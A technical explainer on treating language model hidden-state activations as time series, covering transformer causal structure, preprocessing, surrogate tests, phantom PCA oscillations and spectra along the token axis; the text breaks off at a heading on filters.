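# Treating language model activations as time series: neuroscience signal methods applied along the token sequence

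## What is recorded, and how it differs from a brain signal

A large language model predicts text. It processes a passage as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and for each token it computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, to predict the next one. A passage of a thousand tokens yields a thousand sets of activations in order. Neuroscientists have long worked with similar sequences, such as voltages or blood-oxygen levels sampled over time, and have many methods for finding rhythms, decay times and rules of change in them. Some researchers now apply those methods to language models, treating position in the text as time.

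The formulas work on any ordered list of numbers, but the meaning of a result depends on how those numbers were produced. Language models and brains produce them differently in several ways.

### From text to an array of numbers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. *CSR* (2026) defines a token as a substring from a fixed, finite list. A token is often a whole common word, and sometimes a fragment of a rare word or a comma. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Most language models then pass these vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers that can have from 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

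Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. It turns the match scores into attention weights that sum to one, then uses them to average the value vectors at the same positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. When a model processes the word "it", for instance, a head can draw mostly on the earlier noun to which "it" refers. The second operation is a small feedforward network, which acts on each position separately. Its parameters are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer.

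Both operations add their result to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position a "residual stream", a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It describes attention heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's. The hidden state is the value of this sum after a given layer. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute a probability for every token on its list. To write text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats.

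A recording is an array indexed by token position, layer and unit, where a unit is one recorded quantity, such as one coordinate of the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates in each hidden state, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 × 32 × 4,096, or about 131 million numbers. The 1,000 hidden states at one layer, taken in token order, form a trajectory. A single unit at that layer gives a series of 1,000 numbers, which looks much like the trace from one electrode when plotted.

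### What brain recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical potentials at the scalp. *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI* (Murta, Leite and colleagues, 2014) explains that these mainly reflect slow voltage changes at the synapses of large populations of cortical cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity less directly. Active tissue draws in more blood, which lowers the share of oxygen-depleted haemoglobin and raises the signal. According to *Modulation of the neuronal response in human primary visual cortex*, this rise in blood flow peaks after about six seconds, whereas EEG follows changes over milliseconds. EEG pools cells over centimetres and fMRI over millimetres. A microelectrode beside a cell can record single spikes, the discharges by which neurons signal to one another, each lasting under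 two milliseconds.

Neuroscientists treat all of these as time series because much of what interests them depends on the order of the values. EEG, for example, contains rhythms and responses that unfold after an event. *Language Cognition and Language Computation* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes one such response, which appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when the preceding word makes that word likely.

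A further reason concerns mechanism. Neurons that fire now change the voltage of the neurons they connect to, so present activity helps to cause the activity that follows. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, give the simplest model of this:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state of the neural population, which the analyst estimates from spike counts in bins of, say, 10 milliseconds. The matrix A describes how the circuit changes that state over time, and u(t) is input from the senses and other brain areas. Because A describes a physical circuit, an experimenter can cool or damage the circuit and expect A to change.

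### Which activation can influence which

It is tempting to read a transformer's trajectory in the same way, as if the hidden state at one token turned into the hidden state at the next. The architecture has no such step. Writing h(t, l) for the hidden state at position t after layer l, with the embedding as layer 0, the rule is

h(t, l) = layer l applied to h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(t, l−1).

Everything on the right-hand side belongs to the layer below. Information can move to a later position only by going up a layer, and it can never move to an earlier one.

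A toy model with one unit, two layers and three tokens makes this concrete. Let each layer add to a state the plain average of the states one layer down, taken over that position and all earlier ones. (Real attention computes its weights from the content, and a real layer also has a feedforward network.) With embeddings 4, 0 and 5, the array is:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
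| Layer 2 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Layer 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Embedding | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The layer-1 state at position 3, for example, is 5 + (4 + 0 + 5)/3 = 8, and the state above it is 8 + (8 + 2 + 8)/3 = 14. Suppose an experimenter changes the layer-1 state at position 2 from 2 to 8. The layer-1 state at position 3 stays at 8, because it doesn't depend on the layer-1 state at position 2. But the layer-2 states at positions 2 and 3 both become 16. Overwriting the layer-2 state at position 2 has no effect on position 3, because layer 2 is the last layer.

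By contrast, each layer of a recurrent network, the older design for processing text, takes in the current token's representation and its own hidden state from the previous step, and outputs a new hidden state (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*). If the toy version halves the old state and adds the new input, the inputs 4, 0 and 5 give the states 4, 2 and 6. If the experimenter overwrites the second state with 8, the third becomes 9, so the change affects the same layer at the next step. Shenoy and Kao's equation, with A equal to one half, describes this network's actual computation.

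Successive hidden states in a transformer can be very similar because they are computed from nearly the same earlier positions and because neighbouring text tends to be about the same thing. A matrix that predicts h(t+1, l) from h(t, l) may therefore fit well, but it describes a statistical regularity, not a connection in the model.

The upward movement also limits how long a chain of updates can be. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer's representation of an evolving situation shifts to higher layers at later tokens. Something the model computes at layer 20 of 32 can contribute to revisions at later tokens only in layers 21 and above, so the chain can contain at most twelve further revisions.

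When the model generates text, a state has a second route for affecting later positions. The token the model picks at position 2 becomes the input at position 3, so the top state at position 2 can now affect what follows. If the altered state in the toy model led the program to pick a token with embedding 14 instead of 5, the two states above it would change from 8 and 14 to 20 and 30. This route carries limited information, since Llama 3.1 picks from about 128,000 tokens and one choice therefore carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has 4,096 coordinates. The route is absent when the model only reads text someone else wrote, which is one reason to keep recordings of reading and writing separate.

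Unlike standard transformers, some newer designs are recurrent. Latent-thought models feed their own internal vectors back in as input for several steps before they take the next token. In hybrid models, most layers pass a fixed-size state S from one token to the next. *LinearKV* (2026) gives the common form of these layers as S(i) = T(i) S(i−1) + u(i). In Mamba-2, one such design, T(i) is a decay factor between 0 and 1 for each head. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of layer a series comes from before attributing its decay rate to the layer's mechanism.

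### Differences that later steps must respect

A language model produces activations once per token, whereas an EEG amplifier samples at fixed time intervals. A 10 hertz rhythm in EEG is ten cycles per second, but a spectrum along the token axis has units of cycles per token. A comma takes up one step, and a long word may too. Twenty tokens can cover a full sentence of plain English or a few words of a language that the tokenizer splits into small pieces. There is also no activity between tokens. A brain keeps responding to a word during the silence after it, but a model shows a delayed effect only if more tokens follow.

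A forward pass on fixed text gives the same numbers each time, so repeating the measurement adds little information. In brain research, the same stimulus evokes a different response each time, and Murta and colleagues cite work that traces a significant share of this variation in fMRI to ongoing activity unrelated to the task. Averaging over repeats removes it. With a model, the variation has to come from different texts, so the sample size is the number of texts rather than the number of runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that the operations in a forward pass are deterministic, but models running on shared servers can still give varying results. The main reason, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the server groups requests into batches whose size changes with the load. An analyst can avoid most of this variation by running the model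 locally with a fixed batch size.

Later tokens do not change earlier hidden states. The vector at position 50 is the same whether the text ends there or continues for thousands more tokens, so a single pass over the finished text recovers the whole series.

The clearest advantage of recording a model rather than a brain is completeness. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) note in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* that brain interfaces now follow hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, but the inputs to the recorded circuit usually remain unobservable, and researchers must infer them. With EEG, infinitely many arrangements of sources inside the head could also explain the same pattern on the scalp. In a model with open weights, the analyst can record every unit and knows the input exactly, but has no guarantee that the units are natural ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that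 the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate is therefore a less definite object than a neuron. This is a good reason to project hidden states onto a direction chosen for a stated purpose, or to record neurons inside the feedforward network, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

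The difference with the widest consequences is that the latest hidden state does not meet the dynamical systems definition of a state, which is whatever one must know now to determine the future, given the inputs to come. In the toy model, the layer-1 state at position 2 is 2 whether the first two embeddings are 4 and 0 or −5 and 3, but the same third token then produces a layer-1 state of 8 in the first case and 6 in the second. In the toy recurrent network, any history that leads to 2 leads to the same next state, given the same next input.

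The stored context, which consists of the keys and values at every layer for every token so far, determines a transformer's future. Software keeps these in memory as the key-value cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) therefore writes generation as a state-space process in which the old cache and the new token together give the new cache and the output. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the cache as the system's internal state. This state is unusual because an ordinary update only appends to it. For LLaMA-2-7B, an earlier Meta model, Oren and colleagues report a cache of 0.15 gigabytes at 256 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes at 4,096, though they also found that models often do nearly as well with much of it dropped. A system whose state gains dimensions at each step cannot strictly return to an earlier state, which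 complicates applying the concepts of cycles and attractors.

The growing context probably also contributes to drift in the activations' statistics. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the number of dimensions the activations occupy rises steadily through the text, and that their autocorrelation varies with position. Neither happened in a stationary surrogate, an artificial series whose statistics stay constant.

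Finally, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that each hidden state both helps predict the next token and supplies keys and values that all later positions read. Training shapes one vector for both purposes, so a series of hidden states mixes content that matters for a single step with content that the model may use hundreds of tokens later, with no labels to distinguish them.

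### The other time axis

An analyst can also follow one token's vector up through the layers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls this trajectory "vertical" and calls the path of the newest token's state at one fixed layer "horizontal". Both are called "dynamics" in the literature, so it is easy to cite a result about one as if it held for the other.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) is the most explicitly neuroscientific study of the vertical kind. Fernando and Guitchounts gave Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token only. They recorded it twice per layer, before attention and before the feedforward network, which gave 64 steps of 4,096 units for each passage. Across 1,000 passages, the correlation between a unit's value at one step and its value at the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers,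 and higher in later ones. The vector also moved further per step in later layers.

They then plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from step to step and counted the curve's full rotations. The average was 10.74 over the 64 steps, against about zero when they shuffled the layers. They read this as a sign of unstable periodic orbits, which seems too strong. Almost any series that fluctuates will circle in such a plot, always in the same direction, because a quantity rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while it is negative. Shuffling the layers destroys that relation along with any real orbit, so a random series with the same smoothness would have been a stricter comparison.

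The last experiment moved the vector to points on a grid in a two-dimensional summary of the activation space and tested whether later layers brought it back. In the one sentence tested, the vector recovered better after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after moves at layers 0 and 31. The paper places its "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers, which fits these results only loosely.

None of this carries over to the token axis, even where it is sound. The high correlation between layers follows largely from the architecture, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and a modest addition leaves every coordinate close to its old value in any basis. The vector at position t+1 is not produced by adding to the vector at position t. Each layer also has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step, and the process stops after 64 layers. Along the token axis, the weights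 stay the same, new input arrives at every step, and the sequence can run to many thousands of tokens. An attractor is where a system ends up when one rule is applied for a long time. The layer axis meets neither condition, except in looped models, which send the vector through the same layers repeatedly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that hidden states and caches in such models settle over 64 repeated updates. Fernando and Guitchounts list the effect of whole token sequences among the questions they left open.

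## Preparing the series and choosing what to compare it with

To treat activations as a time series, an analyst must first reduce the array of positions, layers and units to something smaller. Each decision in this reduction can create an apparent result or hide a real one, and so can the choice of comparison. A correlation of 0.4, for example, means little until the analyst knows what value unrelated or unstructured data would give.

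### What to record

The model can either read a fixed text or generate its own. With a fixed text, every model and condition receives the same tokens, and the analyst knows exactly where each event of interest occurs. Generated text suits questions about feedback, such as how a model starts repeating itself, but anything that alters the model also alters the text.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem. They recorded GPT-2-medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers, while it wrote 256-token passages. In two conditions they damaged layers 20 to 23, but they recorded from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Information doesn't pass from later layers to earlier ones, so the damage could affect those recordings only through the tokens the damaged model picked. Any difference they found between the intact and damaged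 models must come from the text or from chance. An easy control for such designs is to feed the damaged model's text to the intact model and repeat the measurement.

The best layer depends on the question. The lowest layers mostly reflect the current token, the middle ones mix in more context, and the last ones are more specialised for predicting the next token. It is safer to fix the layer in advance or report all of them, because testing each of 32 layers at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 81% of the time if the tests were independent. Neighbouring layers are highly correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but the same result at layers 14, 15 and 16 is also little more evidence than a result at one of them.

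Single coordinates are the easiest quantity to record. Ugail and Howard randomly chose 32 of the 1,024 coordinates in each of the four layers they studied. But the residual stream has no natural axes, so a random coordinate is a mixture that is hard to interpret. A projection onto a direction is easier to interpret because the analyst defines what the direction represents. To track formality, an analyst could subtract the mean hidden state over informal texts from the mean over formal ones, scale the difference to length one, and take its dot product with the hidden state at each token. The direction should be computed from texts other than those being analyzed, or the series will partly reproduce the contrast used to define it.

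Vector length is a third option. It does not depend on the choice of axes, but it discards direction. For example, the states (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, although they are at right angles. Projecting them onto (0.6, 0.8) distinguishes them, giving 5 and 0.

A series can have one value per token, word or sentence. Keeping one value per token requires no further choices. Words are a better unit for comparing activations with reading times or brain recordings, or for comparing models that split text differently. Researchers usually keep the activation at the last token of each word, because it is the only one of the word's tokens with access to the whole word. With one value per sentence, a text of 1,000 tokens shrinks to perhaps 50 values, which is enough to follow slow changes of topic but little else.

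Averaging the tokens in each sentence also makes long sentences look less variable than short ones. If the fluctuations are independent, the mean of 20 tokens has half the standard deviation of the mean of 5. Keeping only the last token avoids this, but that token is nearly always a full stop, which may not be representative of the sentence. The choice of clock also affects which rhythms look regular. A pattern that recurs every ten words has a constant period on the word clock but a varying one on the token clock, because ten words may take 11 tokens or 18.

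### Contaminants and their treatment

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the hidden state at the first token reach hundreds or thousands of times their usual size. Some models have a similar spike at the first full stop or line break. Suppose a coordinate fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1 over 256 tokens, except that its first value is 500. The whole series has a standard deviation of 31, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary fluctuations to 0.03, leaving a spike followed by a nearly flat line. A second coordinate with the same spike but otherwise unrelated values would correlate with this one at 0.999.

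The first tokens are also special in a way that matters to the model. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged the hidden states at each position over about 32,000 text samples of equal length. The average cancels the content of individual texts and leaves the part that depends on position alone:

p(t) = mean of h(t) over texts, and c(t) = h(t) − p(t)

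Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t in one layer, p(t) is its positional part, and c(t) is its content part. In versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, only about the first four tokens had a distinct positional part after layer 1, but every position had one by layer 7.

Dong and colleagues then deleted the positional part of the first four tokens inside attention and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose from 6.06 to 12.28 in a version with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens in attention, and from 7.56 to over 1,000 in a version with no explicit position encoding. Deleting the content part of the same tokens raised it only to 6.63 and 8.20, respectively. The positional part also seems to produce attention sinks, the high attention weights that many heads give to the first tokens regardless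 of the text.

The analyst should therefore keep the first tokens in the input and drop them only from the recorded series. Dropping four would cover the effect that Dong and colleagues found after layer 1. A plot of vector length against position shows whether more tokens should be dropped for a particular model, and reveals later spikes.

Subtracting p(t) is the natural way to remove components that depend only on position, but estimating p(t) requires averaging over many texts. With only ten, each residual contains minus one tenth of every other text, and the residuals of two unrelated texts correlate at −1/9. With thousands, this effect is negligible. The deletion experiments show that the positional part is not just noise, so subtracting it limits the analysis to what the content contributes.

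Drift that differs from text to text remains after this subtraction. Suppose two units both rise steadily by 10 over a passage while fluctuating independently with a standard deviation of 1. They correlate at 0.89, entirely because both rise. Subtracting a fitted straight line from each brings the correlation close to zero, but also removes any trend that mattered. Taking the difference between successive tokens alters the series more. If the original values are independent, their differences have a lag-one correlation of −0.5.

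Neither method helps if the variance or autocorrelation changes along the text, as *Priors in Time* found for hidden states. One alternative is to compute a statistic at a fixed position across many texts instead of along one text, as that study did to estimate the number of dimensions.

A few coordinates can also have unusually high variance throughout a text. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, it holds 71% of the total variance, so vector lengths and distances depend mostly on that coordinate. The analyst can leave out such coordinates or rescale all coordinates, and should report whether the result depends on the choice.

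Following EEG practice, Ugail and Howard z-scored each series, subtracting its mean (demeaning) and dividing by its standard deviation, so that high-variance units would not dominate. Demeaning removes differences in level between texts. If a formality projection averages 4 in a contract and 1 in a chat log, both average zero afterwards. Demeaning also makes the values in each series sum to zero, so in a series of ten independent values, any two correlate at −1/9 afterwards. It also partly removes any swing that takes longer than the text to complete.

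Z-scoring removes differences in amplitude, so a unit that varies by 0.01 counts as much as one that varies by 10, even if most of the first unit's variation is rounding error. It is often better to compute one mean and one standard deviation per unit over a large reference set of texts. This puts the units on a common scale but keeps the differences between texts.

### How many independent samples there are

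Because neighbouring hidden states tend to be similar, a text of 256 tokens supplies fewer than 256 independent observations. The simplest model of such a series is the first-order autoregressive one, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus fresh noise:

x(t+1) = ρ x(t) + noise

The correlation between values k tokens apart is then ρ to the power k. The uncertainty of the mean depends on all these correlations, because values that err together do not cancel out. If σ² is the variance of the series and T its length, then for long series

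variance of the mean ≈ (σ²/T) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/T) × (1+ρ)/(1−ρ)

If the values were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/T. The series therefore contains as much information about its mean as T(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent values, which is called the effective sample size. For ρ = 0.9 and T = 256, this is 256 × 0.1/1.9, or about 13, though an exact sum for a series this short gives 14. The true standard error is more than four times what the formula for independent samples gives.

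The effective sample size depends on the statistic. For the correlation between two unrelated series of this kind, ρ² replaces ρ in the formula, and 256 tokens are equivalent to about 27 independent samples. Under the usual test, any correlation beyond ±0.12 is significant at the 5% level. But chance correlations between such series have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so roughly half of unrelated pairs would appear significant.

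*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several remedies for these correlations on simulated, slowly drifting signals. One of the best was the "pseudosession method", which applies when the experimenter generated one of the two signals at random. An analyst of language model activations could insert topic changes at random positions in a text and correlate a projection of the activations with the schedule of changes. The same random procedure can then generate 999 schedules that were not used in the text. If the projection tracks the topic changes, its correlation with the real schedule should stand out from its correlations with the others. With natural text, a rough equivalent is to pair the activations from one text with the annotations of another. Drift common to all texts then inflates the null correlations as much as the real one.

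Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials either, because the resulting passages share a topic, vocabulary and style. Ugail and Howard recorded 15 passages per condition and drew each prompt at random from a set of ten, with replacement, so a condition used about eight different prompts on average. They warn of this "pseudo-replication" but still treat each passage as independent in their tests.

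If half the variance of some measure lies between prompts, 15 passages drawn in this way are worth about nine independent ones. Adding passages helps less and less, and with ten prompts even a thousand would be worth fewer than 20 independent ones. The simplest solution is to average the passages from each prompt and then test across prompts. Ugail and Howard suggest a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between prompts separately. Recording more units doesn't make up for a lack of independent passages, because 128 series from one passage all come from the same words.

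### Surrogates and other comparisons

The analyst computes the same statistic on the real series and on many artificial ones, called surrogates. If 9 of 999 surrogates match or exceed the real value, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. The meaning of this p-value depends on which properties of the real series the surrogates keep. The table also includes comparisons that need a new recording.

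| Comparison | Preserves | Destroys | Can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values in shuffled token order | The set of values in each series | All order, including smoothness | That the result needs no order at all |
| Text with its tokens shuffled, run through the model again | Word frequencies, the trained weights, effects of position | Grammar and meaning | That word frequencies or position alone produce the result |
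| Phase-randomised series | Mean, variance, autocorrelation and power spectrum | The timing of events, nonlinear structure | That any linear, stationary process with the same spectrum would do |
| Stationary surrogate | Average statistics of the recording | Changes along the text | That an apparent change with position comes from the estimator or from chance |
| Untrained model on the same text | Architecture, tokenization and input | Everything learned in training | That the architecture and the text suffice |
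| Input embeddings | Which token stands at each position | All use of context | That the pattern is already in the sequence of words |
| Matched text | Length, topic, vocabulary and whatever else the analyst matches | The property under study | That the matched features explain a difference between texts |

Shuffling the recorded values is the most common of these comparisons and the easiest to pass. An autoregressive series with ρ = 0.9 has a lag-one correlation of 0.9, whereas shuffled versions of 256 values have lag-one correlations near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The original series is easy to distinguish from the shuffled ones even though it contains no rhythm, events or nonlinear structure. A significant result against shuffled data therefore shows only that order matters in some way, which is already accepted for hidden states.

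Phase randomisation is stricter. The analyst uses a Fourier transform to split the series into sine waves, keeps the size of each wave, shifts its starting point by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. Using the same random shift for every unit at each frequency also preserves the correlations between units. The method spreads any spike over the whole series, so the first tokens have to be removed beforehand. It also treats the end of the series as joined to its beginning, so strong drift should be removed first to avoid an artificial jump between the two.

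Stationary surrogates, like the one in *Priors in Time*, are useful for testing claims about change along the text. One way to make them is to fit a single autoregressive model to the pooled recordings and generate new series from it.

An untrained model can produce very smooth series. If an attention head with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly, its output is close to a running average over all earlier tokens. Even with independent inputs, the running averages at positions 100 and 101 have a correlation of 0.995. High autocorrelation in a trained model therefore comes partly from the architecture.

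Running the same analysis on the token embeddings can show which rhythms were already present in the input. For example, a list with an entry every 12 tokens repeats its punctuation every 12 tokens, so a rhythm of that length will appear before the first layer. Ugail and Howard varied the layers, units and random seeds in their robustness checks but included no surrogate series. Those checks show that their measure is stable, but it could still reflect smoothness or the choice of words.

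### Rhythms that principal component analysis creates

Because 4,096 series are too many to inspect at once, analysts often reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first few components often look like clean waves when plotted against token position. Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that such waves can appear in data with no oscillation. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording name the two conditions that produce them in Shinn's work: signals that are smooth in time or space, and copies of one brief signal shifted relative to one another.

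Smooth data produces waves because PCA finds the patterns that most efficiently reconstruct the table of similarities between hidden states at every pair of positions. In smooth data, similarity is high between nearby positions and falls with distance. The patterns are the eigenvectors of this table, and they are what the component scores show when plotted against position. If similarity depends only on distance, they are approximately sines and cosines. The slowest wave comes first because, like the data, it has similar values at neighbouring positions.

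Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked this out for a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last. For a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k follows

cos(πkt/n), with a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance

For 1,000 tokens, the first component is a wave with a period of 2,000 tokens and accounts for 61% of the variance. The second has a period of 1,000 tokens and accounts for 15%, and the third has a period of 667 tokens and accounts for 7%. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and other pairs trace Lissajous curves. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely.

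Unlike a random walk, hidden states do not drift without limit. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed the first-order autoregressive series and found that its components are still sinusoids, but the variance is spread more evenly among them. By their formula, the first component accounts for only about 7% of the variance when ρ = 0.9 and there are 256 tokens. In practice, the slow components then mix, and the waves look less clean. A first component with more than half the variance suggests strong drift, or one of the high-variance coordinates described above.

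Small shifts have a similar effect. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all produce the same bump of activity z(t), each with its own small delay τ. For small delays, z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA therefore finds the bump as one component and its slope, which is positive and then negative, as another. Higher-order terms in this expansion add components with more oscillations. The same could happen in a language model if several units responded to a noun one or two tokens apart, or if the tokenizer split the noun into more pieces in some texts than in others.

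Apparent low dimensionality can be just as misleading. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied economic-style data with many series that drift without a common cause. A few principal components still explained nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of components selected only a few. Tests often found no drift in what remained after those components were removed, which made the components look like the source of the drift. Drifting hidden states could produce the same misleading results.

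Interpretability researchers have also encountered phantom waves along axes other than the token sequence. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes plots of activations across layers in which one component develops steadily with depth and another peaks in the middle layers and returns to baseline. A random walk gives the same pair of curves, so the curves alone are not evidence of two distinct processes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which follows small models through training, interprets a turning point in such a plot only because separate measurements of the models' error show the same trend.

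Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, tried to rule out phantom oscillations directly. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the embeddings of proton numbers formed a helix in the first three components. In phantom oscillations, they note, each component has its own single frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Their components also separated even from odd proton numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce. The networks also kept most of their accuracy when only the leading components remained. This second check is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because components with most of the variance will usually preserve most of the accuracy whether or not the waves in them mean anything.

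A simpler check on the token axis is to change the window. The periods of a phantom wave are fixed fractions or multiples of the window length, so cutting a recording from 1,000 tokens to 500 halves them, while a real rhythm keeps its period. Moving the window 100 tokens further along also moves the phantom wave's peaks by 100 tokens, but a real event stays at the same word.

For claims about whole populations of units, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a more general test in *Structure in neural population recordings*. The test checks whether a pattern in population activity is an expected by-product of simpler correlations across times, neurons and experimental conditions. Its surrogates keep all three sets of correlations and are otherwise as random as possible. For a language model, the corresponding three axes are token positions, units and texts. If the surrogates show a loop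 as often as the recording does, smoothness and correlated units are enough to explain it.

The result of such a test also depends on the number of units tested. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 of these surrogate data sets to test for rotations in neural activity. The rotations were significant in the full population, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the much smaller number of muscle signals. An analyst who reduces 4,096 coordinates to ten projections before testing can expect a similar loss of power, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that the structure is absent.

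## Frequency spectra and filters along the token axis

A spectrum shows how much of a unit's variation is slow and how much is fast. Neuroscientists often compute one early in an EEG analysis because brain rhythms appear in it as peaks. The same calculation works on a unit's activations over a text, but most features of the resulting spectrum can be explained without any oscillation in the model.

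### Computing a spectrum

The discrete Fourier transform compares a series with waves of different frequencies. Let x(0), …, x(T−1) be one unit's activations over T tokens, with the mean subtracted. For each whole number k up to T/2, the analyst multiplies the series by a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles over the text, and adds up the products:

a(k) = Σ x(t) cos(2πkt/T), b(k) = Σ x(t) sin(2πkt/T)

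P(k) = (a(k)² + b(k)²)/T

The power P(k) is large if the series rises and falls in step with a wave of frequency k/T cycles per token, wherever in its cycle the wave starts. The wave's period is T/k tokens.

Suppose a unit responds to every fourth token, so that eight tokens give 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0. After subtracting the mean, the power is 2 at k = 2 and k = 4 (1/4 and 1/2 cycles per token) and zero elsewhere. The second peak, called a harmonic, appears because a train of brief pulses is not a sine wave. Any pattern that repeats every p tokens can have peaks at 1/p, 2/p, 3/p and so on, all of which come from the same repetition.

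The highest frequency that activations sampled once per token can show is 0.5 cycles per token, because a wave needs at least two tokens to go up and down. Thinning the series lowers this limit and can create false rhythms. If a unit alternates between 1 and −1 and the analyst keeps only every third token, the values still alternate, but the apparent period is six tokens instead of two. Engineers call this aliasing and prevent it by smoothing the signal before thinning it.

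In a text of T tokens, neighbouring frequencies lie 1/T apart. An analyst therefore needs at least 156 tokens to distinguish a rhythm of 12 tokens from one of 13, since 1/12 − 1/13 = 1/156. Slow rhythms are the hardest to locate because the longest periods on the frequency grid are far apart. In a text of 256 tokens, they are 256, 128 and about 85 tokens.

A rhythm of 12 tokens completes 21⅓ cycles in 256 tokens, so it falls between two frequencies on the grid, and some of its power leaks into other frequencies. Drift leaks even more, because of the artificial jump between the end of the text and its beginning. The spectrum of a straight upward trend falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, and looks like a mixture of slow rhythms. After subtracting any trend, the analyst can multiply the series by a window that fades to zero at both ends, such as the Hann window, ½ − ½cos(2πt/T).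 This reduces leakage but makes each peak about twice as wide and gives the ends of the text little weight.

If the first-token spike of 500 from the previous section were left in, it would add about 977 to the power at every frequency. The ordinary fluctuations contribute an average of about 1, so the spectrum would look flat.

The spectrum of one text is very noisy, and a longer text adds frequencies but does not make the estimate at each one more precise. For random data, the standard deviation of the power at one frequency is about as large as its expected value. With 127 frequencies, the largest power in such data is on average 5.4 times the mean, so a single peak of that height is not evidence of a rhythm. Averaging the spectra of 100 texts of equal length reduces the standard deviation to about 10% of the expected value. Averaging the series themselves would not work as well, because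 rhythms that start at different points in different texts would cancel out.

### Persistence and rhythm

The first-order autoregressive series from the previous section, in which each value is ρ times the last plus fresh noise, has no rhythm. Its spectrum is nevertheless far from flat:

P(f) = s²/(1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos 2πf)

Here s² is the variance of the noise. With ρ = 0.9 and s² = 1, the power is 1/0.1² = 100 at frequency zero and 1/1.9², or about 0.28, at frequency 0.5, a ratio of 361. Half of the variance lies at periods longer than 60 tokens, even though values 60 tokens apart have a correlation of only 0.002. A concentration of power at low frequencies therefore shows that the series is persistent, but not that anything in the model cycles slowly or that any content lasts as long as those periods.

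An oscillation should appear as a peak above this sloping background. Suppose the series covers 240 tokens and also contains a wave with a period of 12 tokens and an amplitude of 0.5. The wave accounts for only 2% of the variance, but it adds 15 to the power at 1/12 cycles per token, where the background is about 4. The total of about 19 stands out from the power at neighbouring frequencies, although the power at the lowest frequency is about 94. If the text were twice as long, the wave's contribution would double to 30 while the background stayed at 4. A peak that grows with text length is therefore a useful sign of a rhythm that keeps its period throughout the text.

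To test such a peak, the analyst can fit an autoregressive model, generate 999 artificial series from it, and record each series' largest ratio of power to background across all frequencies. The real peak's ratio should exceed nearly all of these maxima. Phase-randomised surrogates don't work here because they have the same spectrum as the data, including the peak. A model with a single ρ may fit poorly if the unit mixes several timescales, and a higher-order model then gives a better estimate of the background.

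### Filters

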